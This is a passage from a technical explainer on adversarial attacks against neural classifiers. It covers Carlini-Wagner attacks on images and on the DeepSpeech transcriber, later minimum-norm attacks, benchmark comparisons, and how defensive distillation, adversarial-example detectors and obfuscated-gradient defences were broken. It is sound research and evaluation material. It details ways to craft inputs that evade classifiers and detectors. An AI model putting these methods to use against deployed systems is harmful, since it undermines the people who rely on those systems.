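In the two-pixel classifier from the previous section, the $L_2$ attack finds the change (−0.16, −0.12). The source logit is $4x_1 + 3x_2$, so changing the first pixel reduces the margin by 0.64 and changing the second reduces it by 0.36. The $L_0$ attack freezes the second pixel because it contributes less, then runs the $L_2$ attack again. The first pixel must now change by −0.25, which raises the $L_2$ distance from 0.20 to 0.25 but lowers the $L_0$ distance from 2 to 1.

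(The paper's formula freezes the pixel with the smallest $g_i\delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient of $f$. A helpful change lowers $f$ and makes this product negative, so the formula taken literally would freeze the most useful pixel. The explanation beside it makes clear that the size of the reduction is meant.)

A simpler rule, freezing the pixel that changed least, gave $L_0$ distances about 1.5 times as large. Neither rule guarantees the smallest possible set of pixels, because the attack never reconsiders a frozen pixel. To save time, each round starts from the previous round's solution. The attack sets the constant $c$ to a very low value at first, such as $10^{-4}$, and doubles it until the $L_2$ attack succeeds.

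The best earlier $L_0$ attack was the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. It starts with no pixels changed and changes them two at a time. For each pair, it uses gradients to estimate how much changing both pixels would affect the target class's score ($\alpha$) and all the other scores together ($\beta$). Among the pairs with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$, it picks the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$ and sets both pixels to an extreme value. One version uses logits as the scores, and another uses softmax probabilities.

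The table gives the mean number of changes each attack needed. Every attack succeeded on every image, except where the table shows a success rate in brackets.

| Images and target | C&W | JSMA, logits | JSMA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST, random | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| MNIST, hardest | 33 | 180 (98%) | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 5.9 | 20 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 13 | 58 | 110 |
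| CIFAR-10, hardest | 24 | 150 | 240 |

Even the better version of JSMA needed two to six times as many changes. Carlini and Wagner recorded JSMA as always failing on ImageNet because comparing all pairs would take about $2^{36}$ operations at every step. Their attack succeeded on every ImageNet image, with a mean of 48 changes for the easiest target, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest. It was 2 to 10 times slower than JSMA, even after they had made JSMA 50 times faster. Its changes are also easier to see than those of the $L_2$ attack, because a few pixels have to change a lot.

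### L∞: lowering a ceiling

The $L_\infty$ distance does have a slope, but only for the pixel with the largest change. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The distance term shrinks the first change and has no effect on the second, so the next step may leave them at 0.49 and 0.50. The term then shrinks only the second, and the two can keep alternating with hardly any progress. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner got very poor results when they minimised $\|\delta\|_\infty + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$ directly.

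They replaced the distance with a penalty on every change above a ceiling $\tau$:

$$\min_\delta \; c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \left(|\delta_i| - \tau\right)^+$$

With $\tau = 0.45$, both pixels in the example exceed the ceiling, so the penalty pulls both back at once. The paper leaves out the absolute value signs, but without them the attack could darken pixels with no penalty. The ceiling starts at 1. Whenever the attack keeps every change below the ceiling, the ceiling drops to 0.9 times its value and the attack continues from its current solution. Otherwise the search ends.

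For the two-pixel classifier, the smallest successful $L_\infty$ change lowers both pixels by 1/7, or about 0.143. The attack succeeds with the ceiling at 0.150 but fails at 0.135, so it can end slightly above the minimum.

Carlini and Wagner compared this attack with two gradient sign methods. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in a single step:

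$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x, t))$$

The iterative version, by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, takes several smaller steps and keeps the total change within $\varepsilon$, much as PGD does. Both versions are fixed-budget attacks, so Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which each succeeded. The table shows the mean $L_\infty$ distance over successful attacks, with success rates below 100% in brackets.

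| Images and target | C&W | Fast gradient sign | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| MNIST, random | 0.16 | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 |
| MNIST, hardest | 0.23 | none (0%) | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.0092 | 0.015 (99%) | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.013 | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.019 | 0.34 (1%) | 0.023 |
| ImageNet, easiest | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
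| ImageNet, random | 0.006 | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| ImageNet, hardest | 0.01 | none (0%) | 0.03 (98%) |

The paper's abstract claims that its attacks are "often much more effective (and never worse)" than earlier ones. The CIFAR-10 result for the easiest target contradicts this. Both C&W and the iterative method succeeded on every image there, but C&W's mean distance was 18% larger, a difference of only about a third of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale. The body of the paper more cautiously calls the $L_\infty$ attacks comparable in quality to prior work, which fits the table. C&W's advantage over the iterative method is clearest for random and hard targets on ImageNet.

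The paper also overstates the ImageNet result when it says that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel value is enough to produce any desired label. Flipping that bit changes the value by one brightness level, a distance of 0.0039. This matches the mean distance for the easiest target, but random targets averaged about 1.5 levels and the hardest about 2.5.

### The same attack on speech

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) applied the same construction to Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech. The attacker takes a recording and a target phrase, and looks for a small change to the waveform that makes the network transcribe the recording as exactly that phrase. As with images, the attacker has full access to the network.

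The misclassification term had to change because a transcriber doesn't have one score per possible phrase. DeepSpeech divides the audio into 50 frames per second and, for each frame, gives a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol. To turn a sequence of these symbols into text, it merges adjacent repeats and then removes the blanks, so "a a b blank blank b" becomes "abb". Many sequences produce the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of theirs. Carlini and Wagner replaced $f$ with the negative logarithm of this sum, called the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which is also the network's training loss.

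They measured the perturbation by its loudness relative to the recording:

$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

This is the $L_\infty$ distance on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB, the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's. Because of the oscillation problem, they again used a ceiling that comes down in stages:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC}(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \leq \tau$$

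Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong transcriptions at random for each. The attack produced the exact target transcription every time, and the noise it added averaged −31 dB relative to the recording. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per example when generating ten at once.

The CTC loss has the same drawback that cross-entropy has for images. If the target is "ABCD" and the network already transcribes "ABCX", the loss keeps falling as the "A" becomes more distinct, although only the "X" needs to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage, which kept the first result's alignment of letters to frames and applied a clipped difference like $f_6$ to each frame. Each frame had its own constant $c_i$, so a difficult letter could have a large constant without raising it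 for the easy ones. This lowered the mean distortion to −38 dB, but the results were reliable only against greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest symbol in each frame. Under beam search, which compares several alignments, the transcription was often close to the target but not identical.

| Task | Mean distortion | Peak relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to another phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
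| Same, with the second stage | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Speech to 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Classical music to a phrase | −20 dB | 10% |

Hiding speech was easier still: the attack could make DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase as silence with distortion below −45 dB.

These adversarial examples stopped working when Carlini and Wagner played them through a speaker and re-recorded them, or added slight random noise. The attack could produce versions that withstood noise or MP3 compression, but the perturbations were roughly 10 dB louder for noise and 15 dB louder for MP3. The perturbations were also easier to hear than the 2018 description of them as "nearly inaudible" suggests. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, wrote that people could easily identify the perturbations in existing targeted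 attacks. Their own attack hid the changes under louder sounds in the recording and still made the system transcribe every target sentence. They confirmed with a listening study that the changes were effectively imperceptible. They also made examples that survived simulated room distortions, a step towards examples that work when played aloud.

### Attacks without the search for c

Searching for $c$ takes most of C&W's running time, because each candidate value needs its own run of gradient descent. The $L_0$ version also repeats the optimisation each time it freezes a pixel, and the $L_\infty$ version does so each time it lowers the ceiling on pixel changes. Later minimum-norm attacks drop $c$ and control the size of the perturbation directly.

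DDN, from *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction. A separate rule sets its length, making the next perturbation slightly shorter if the current image fools the network and slightly longer if it doesn't. Suppose DDN starts on the two-pixel classifier at length 0.25 and adjusts by 5% each time. The gradient points the right way from the start, so only the length has to change. Lengths of 0.238, 0.226, 0.214 and 0.204 succeed, 0.193 fails, and the next attempt is 0.203, close to the minimum of 0.2. This search doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, whereas the right value of $c$ does. On real networks, DDN matched the best known $L_2$ distances with as few as 100 iterations, which made it fast enough for adversarial training.

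FMN (fast minimum-norm attack), which Maura Pintor and colleagues published in 2021, extends this idea to other distances, including $L_0$ and $L_\infty$. It takes gradient steps within a limit $\varepsilon$, which it tightens after a success and loosens after a failure.

FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack), by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, uses the same linear approximation as DeepFool but biases each step towards the original image, to keep the total perturbation short. Once it has crossed the boundary, it moves part of the way back and tries again. (FAB is also one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test of robustness.)

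For $L_0$, *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count of changed pixels with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta, \sigma) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 of a pixel, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, and an unchanged pixel counts as zero. Unlike the true count, this sum has a slope that pushes small changes back towards zero. The attack lowers the misclassification loss until the network misclassifies the image, then lowers the approximate count, switching between the two as needed. It can restore many pixels to their original values in one optimisation, whereas C&W runs a new $L_2$ attack for every pixel it freezes.

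### C&W's present standing

Cinà and colleagues tested C&W and its successors under the same budget in AttackBench: 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They ran every attack untargeted and scored it by its "optimality". For each image, they took the smallest distance that any attack had found, and compared the resulting curve of robust accuracy with the curve from a single attack:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

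Here $\rho$ is the accuracy on unaltered images, $\varepsilon_0$ is the distance at which the best curve reaches zero, and each $A$ is the area under a curve up to $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose the smallest known distances for five images are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.0, and an attack's distances are all 20% longer. The best area is 1.04 and the attack's area is 1.168, so its optimality is (2 − 1.168)/(2 − 1.04), or 87%.

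The table shows the $L_2$ scores on five CIFAR-10 models. The figures for C&W, FMN and FAB come from the attack library AdvLib, and those for DDN come from another library, Foolbox.

| Model | C&W | DDN | FMN | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.0% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| Certified defence | 58.2% | 88.7% | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 81.3% | 97.9% | 93.7% | 97.4% |
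| Gradient obfuscation | 79.0% | 83.2% | 81.2% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 94.4% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Mean | 81.8% | 92.9% | 90.8% | 75.4% |
| Mean forward passes | 913 | 998 | 998 | 313 |
| Mean backward passes | 912 | 998 | 998 | 1,419 |

C&W is still close to the best attacks on the undefended model but falls well behind on some of the defended models, which people most need to test. It used almost as many passes as DDN but found larger perturbations. Its mean result puts it around the middle of the 15 $L_2$ attacks in the benchmark. FAB beat C&W on four models but failed almost completely on the fifth, where the defence obscures the gradients. DeepFool failed there too, probably because both attacks depend on a linear approximation that the defence makes unreliable.

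The limit of 2,000 passes puts C&W at a disadvantage, because most implementations allow far more steps for the search over $c$, and Cinà and colleagues had to cut that search down to fit. C&W might do better than its ranking shows if it ran longer. Its mean $L_2$ score also varied widely by library, from 65% to 82% across five libraries. On the model trained for unseen attacks, the CleverHans version reached 95.2%, compared with 81.3% for AdvLib's.

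C&W did worse for $L_\infty$, where it was among the five lowest-ranked attacks on CIFAR-10, scoring 62.5% with 1,321 forward and 640 backward passes. It was supposed to always do at least as well as the iterative gradient sign method, which scored 94.6%. For $L_0$, σ-zero came first with 98.4%, but the published results don't include C&W's $L_0$ attack, so they don't show how far ahead of it σ-zero is.

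Small differences in these scores call for caution. The benchmark's creators include developers of DDN, FMN and σ-zero, although they have released their code for others to check. Some scores also look wrong. On the undefended model, a faulty implementation of another attack made a single forward pass and fooled the network on only 5.2% of images, yet it scored 66%. By the definition above, an attack that rarely succeeds should score close to zero. The comparison between C&W and DDN is safer, because both succeeded on most or all images.

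C&W is still a common test. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for models of tabular data, describes it as state-of-the-art, though AttackBench's results no longer support that claim for images. *AdvScan* (2026) uses it alongside PGD and the fast gradient sign method to test a detector of adversarial examples, and notes that it needs significantly more computation than the other two. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) runs it as a separate check beside AutoAttack. A C&W result gives a valid upper bound on robustness, but DDN will usually give a tighter one with the same amount of computation.

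Newer work combines several minimum-norm attacks, because none is best on every image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed number of passes among attacks according to how much each one improves the result. Some attacks get only 100 to 200 passes, since further steps rarely shorten their perturbations. For $L_2$, a combination limited to 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defended models, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes.

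## How the C&W attack overturned defensive distillation and later defences

Carlini and Wagner developed their attacks to test defensive distillation, a training method that seemed to stop adversarial examples almost completely. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that distillation cut the success rate of one attack on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. Less than a year later, Carlini and Wagner fooled distilled networks on every image they tried.

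### The four steps of defensive distillation

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had devised distillation to shrink large networks. A small network learns from the probabilities that a large one produces, which carry more information than the labels. For example, a badly written 7 is labelled only "7", but a network might give it a 0.6 probability of being a 7 and a 0.4 probability of being a 1. Papernot and colleagues wanted to make a network more robust rather than smaller, so they used two networks of the same size.

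The method divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at $T = 1$, but 0.340, 0.333 and 0.327 at $T = 100$. The defender then takes four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
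2. Run the training images through this network at the same temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities instead of the labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected the recorded probabilities to keep the second network from overfitting its training images. They also expected smaller gradients, which would force an attacker to make larger changes. To test the defence, they ran JSMA, the $L_0$ attack that changes two pixels at a time, on 100 images from each collection. They tried to get each image classified as each of the nine wrong classes, allowing at most 112 changed values.

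| Temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks, such as L-BFGS or the fast gradient sign method, might still work. But they wrote that it was "not clear" how an attacker who knew about the defence could exploit that knowledge.

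### Why the earlier attacks failed

The earlier attacks failed because the defender trains the network at one temperature and uses it at another. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1. At temperature $T = 100$, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network can get there only by making its logits about 100 times larger. At test time the division stops, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found a mean of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

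Suppose distillation turns logits of 5, 3 and 1 into 500, 300 and 100:

| Logits | Temperature | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 500, 300, 100 | 100 (training) | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 500, 300, 100 | 1 (testing) | 1 | $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-174}$ |

The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the last two probabilities as exactly 0. The gradient vanishes too, because the slope of a class's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. For the second class, this slope is 0.103 in the first row and about $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$ in the last, which also rounds to 0. An attack that uses the gradient of the probabilities then has no direction to move in, even if the boundary is close.

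L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities all failed for this reason. In exact arithmetic, L-BFGS should have avoided the problem, because it minimises $-\log F_t$ and the logarithm cancels the flattening. But a program that computes the probability first rounds it to 0 before taking the logarithm.

The version of JSMA that uses logits also failed, but Carlini and Wagner's explanation for this is weaker. They point out that the attack treats every logit as equally important. It will not change a pixel if doing so raises the target's logit by 10 but raises another class's logit by 15, even if that other class still has no chance of being predicted. They argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by enlarging the logits. However, multiplying every logit by 100 would not change which pixels the attack selects, so distillation must also have altered the logits in some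 other way.

Some of the original evidence for the defence now looks like evidence of saturation. Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation at $T = 100$ reduced gradients by a factor of more than $10^{30}$, and took this to mean that the network had become smoother. The mean gradient was below $10^{-40}$ on 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They worked in 32-bit arithmetic, which can barely represent numbers that small, so many of these gradients were probably zero.

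Their confidence figures support the same conclusion. At $T = 20$, the mean confidence on CIFAR-10 was 81.06%, counting wrong answers as zero. The network classified 81.39% of images correctly, so its mean confidence on those images was above 99%.

Papernot and colleagues' mathematical argument had a related gap. They showed that a higher temperature reduces the gradients if the logits stay the same, and suggested that this lower sensitivity would persist after the temperature returned to 1, because the weights do not change. But during training, the logits grow by roughly the factor that the temperature divides out. Papernot and colleagues had said that this part of their explanation needed further formal analysis.

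### Restoring the gradient

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) first broke the defence with a small modification to JSMA. The modified attack divides the logits by $T$ again before computing the softmax, which restores the gradients without changing the class the network picks. It also simplifies JSMA by choosing one pixel at a time. It reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The attack had been tuned for distilled networks, however, so the comparison favours the ordinary one.

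C&W doesn't need the repair because its misclassification term compares logits directly. In the example, the first logit exceeds the second by 200 instead of 2, but changing either logit still changes the difference by the same amount. The larger scale only affects the constant $c$, which the attack searches for anyway.

Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks at $T = 100$ and ran all three of their attacks on them. Every attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the mean distances for random targets.

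| Images and distance | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $L_0$ | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| MNIST, $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST, $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_0$ | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "added almost no value". This fits their MNIST results better than their CIFAR-10 results, where distillation increased the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances to adversarial examples by about four-fifths. But the attack still found adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.023, which is only about six brightness levels out of 255.

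Carlini and Wagner also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST with values of $T$ from 1 to 100. JSMA, the weaker attack, again failed more often as the temperature rose. With C&W, the correlation between temperature and mean $L_2$ distance was −0.05, so a higher temperature gave no extra protection against it.

Carlini and Wagner admit that they could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed against defensive distillation when the logits were divided by $T$. For this result they cite *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), a follow-up by two of the defence's creators.

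### Fooling a distilled network without its gradients

Carlini and Wagner then broke the defence a second way, using adversarial examples built on a different network. This attack needs no gradients from the distilled network, so saturation can't interfere with it. It relies on the confidence parameter $\kappa$, the minimum margin by which the target's logit must exceed all the others. If an image only just crosses the first network's boundary, the second network may still classify it correctly, because its boundary lies in a slightly different place. A higher $\kappa$ pushes the image further past the first boundary.

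They first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training images, and raised $\kappa$ from 0 to 40. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the second network rose steadily and levelled off near 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$, so distillation made transfer harder but didn't prevent it.

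The extra confidence requires larger changes to the input. In Carlini and Wagner's later MNIST experiments, adversarial examples that transferred between ordinary networks 98% of the time had a mean $L_2$ distance of 5.1, compared with about 2 for those built directly on the network under attack. A transfer test can therefore show that a defence fails, but it gives only a loose upper bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input.

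Carlini and Wagner recommended testing any new defence with adversarial examples made on an undefended network. If those examples still work, an attacker doesn't need the defended network's gradients.

### The defenders' reply

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) acknowledged that attackers could now evade their method, both by transfer and by optimisation. They attributed its failure against optimisation to gradient masking.

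Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. The first network classifies each training image about 20 times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons on each run. The more its logits vary between runs, the more uncertain it is. The second network then learns from labels that split the probability between the correct class and the outlier class:

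$$k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\max \sigma}, \qquad k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - k_{\text{outlier}}$$

Here $\sigma(x)$ is the variance for image $x$ and $\alpha$ is a weight they set to 0.9. An image with half the maximum variance gets a label of 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. They also added a penalty on the logits during training, aimed at very small perturbations.

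Papernot and McDaniel tested this version only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary. Accuracy on ordinary images was 97.28%, down from 98.41% without the defence. The network recognised or rejected a large share of the adversarial examples from JSMA and a fast gradient method at $L_2$ distances below 4. Against an optimisation attack from Carlini and Wagner's work, they found an "evasion window" for $\kappa$ between 2 and 2.5. An attacker can choose $\kappa$, so the new version already had a known weakness when they published it.

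More encouragingly, attacks transferred from other networks did no better than direct ones, which suggests this version relied less on gradient masking. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) says the extension addresses the original's numerical instabilities, but notes that defensive distillation can be seen as gradient masking. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes it more cautiously, as an attempt to bypass the masking.

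Two popular ways to detect adversarial examples at the time were to add an extra class for them to the classifier and to measure the model's uncertainty using dropout. Carlini and Wagner tested a detector of each kind in the same year.

### Ten detectors

A detector rejects suspicious inputs instead of trying to label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first ran C&W against the undefended classifier and checked whether the detector flagged the resulting inputs. Next they attacked the classifier and detector together, with full access to both. When only the second attack succeeded, they also simulated an attacker who knew the type of detector but not its weights.

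Several detectors in the table rely on principal component analysis (PCA), which represents an image as a list of components ordered by how much they vary across the training images. All distances are mean $L_2$ distances, and the figure for an MNIST network without a detector was 2.05.

| Detector | C&W, unaware of the detector | C&W, adapted to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | 98.5% detected on MNIST | 100% success at 2.26 |
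| Separate network that examines the image | 98% accuracy on MNIST | 100% success at 2.31 |
| Network that examines inner layers | 81% detected, 28% false alarms on CIFAR-10 | Evaded, distance up from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| PCA of the pixels | Detected on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| Classifier limited to the leading components | Not tested separately | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
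| PCA of inner layers | 62% detected, 37% false alarms on MNIST | Not needed |
| Statistical test on whole sets of images | No difference found | Not needed |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Detected on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST at 3.81 |
| Disagreement between runs with dropout | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, at 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
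| Blurring the image first | 80% corrected on MNIST | Evaded with no increase in distance |

The first row shows how misleading an unadapted attack can be. The detector caught almost every adversarial example built on the undefended network, but when Carlini and Wagner ran C&W directly against the defended network, the attack succeeded every time, with a mean distance only 10% higher.

For detectors that are separate from the classifier, they built a combined function that C&W could attack as if it were one network. If the classifier has $N$ classes with logits $Z_F$, and the detector gives a score $Z_D$ that is positive for suspicious images, the combined function is

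$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{for } i \leq N \\ (Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{for } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose an altered image has a logit of 6 for the target class and 5 for the correct one. The classifier is already wrong, but if the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class has the highest logit, at 1.5 × 6 = 9. C&W must still close the gap of 3 between the extra class and the target. Once the detector's score falls to −0.5, the extra class's logit is only 3, and the image fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner chose this function because it is mostly linear, so a single value of $c$ can work throughout the search.

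To evade the detector based on similarity to training images, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to the C&W objective. This penalty reaches zero once the image looks at least as typical as the median training image. They first ran the ordinary attack, then started the modified attack from its result, so that each stage could have its own $c$.

#### The dropout detector

The dropout detector was the hardest to beat. It runs a randomised network about 30 times and rejects the image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a combined function like $G$, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Stopping the evaluation there would have made the defence look fairly strong. They traced the attack's failure to the detector's uncertainty score, which uses softmax probabilities instead of logits, so no single value of $c$ worked throughout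 the search.

They then dropped the uncertainty score from the attack. They drew $K$ fixed versions of the network, each with a different random selection of neurons switched off, and minimised the sum of their misclassification terms:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

If all of these versions pick the target class, a new random version will probably pick it too, and the detector measures little disagreement. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual distance, but the changes were still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered this defence the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

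#### A clue that existed only in MNIST

Some detectors relied on a quirk of their test images. The PCA detector worked on MNIST because the border pixels of its digits are almost always exactly black, while adversarial changes made them slightly brighter. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference. The detector based on similarity to training images did even worse on CIFAR-10, since 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical than the originals.

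### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, defenders routinely tested against iterative attacks such as PGD and C&W, and some new defences seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine such defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They included only papers that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design prevents an attacker from computing useful gradients. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set.

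Athalye and colleagues used PGD for $L_\infty$ limits and C&W's objective for $L_2$ limits. Both attacks need a usable gradient, and the researchers' method for getting one depended on what was wrong with the defended model's gradient.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, often because the defence includes a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the slope is zero.

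The remedy is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the way forward, but on the way back computes the gradient as if a smooth approximation had taken its place. If a preprocessing step $g$ returns nearly the same image, as JPEG compression does, the simplest approximation is to treat it as having no effect:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

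These gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the approximation in the forward pass as well worked much worse or not at all.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that change the input or the network at random. Suppose the slope at some pixel is +3 on half of the runs and −1 on the other half. The average is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel value, but a single run points the wrong way half the time. The average of ten runs has the right sign about 95% of the time. Athalye and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over many random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT):

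$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

Here $t$ is one random transformation. One of the defences resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. The strongest attack in the paper that proposed it left the network with 32.8% accuracy, and the paper dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

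**Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation. Some defences repeatedly adjust an image to make it look more natural before classifying it, which acts like an extremely deep network. An attacker can avoid this problem by searching only among images that the adjustment would not change. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only such images, and optimises $z$ without computing a gradient through the chain. Athalye and colleagues often used BPDA here too.

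The table shows the accuracy remaining after their attacks, for each defence on its own. The image collections and limits differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Images | Remedy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations, including JPEG compression | ImageNet | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | High-confidence examples | 5% |
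| Randomly switching off neurons | CIFAR-10 | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which adjusts images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, which replaces images with generated ones | MNIST | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | None needed | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None needed | 15% |

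The detector in the third row failed against high-confidence adversarial examples from an attacker who ignored it. Defense-GAN was the only defence they broke just partly. They showed that adversarial examples existed among the images its generator could produce, so even a perfect version of the defence would fail. But the real version reproduced those images imperfectly, which disrupted the attack.

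The last two defences did not obfuscate their gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below the claimed levels. The claims for cascade adversarial training were modest because the original evaluation had already included a strong optimisation attack.

Obfuscation can also make adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The combined network had trained on examples from a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

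### Adapting the attack to the defence

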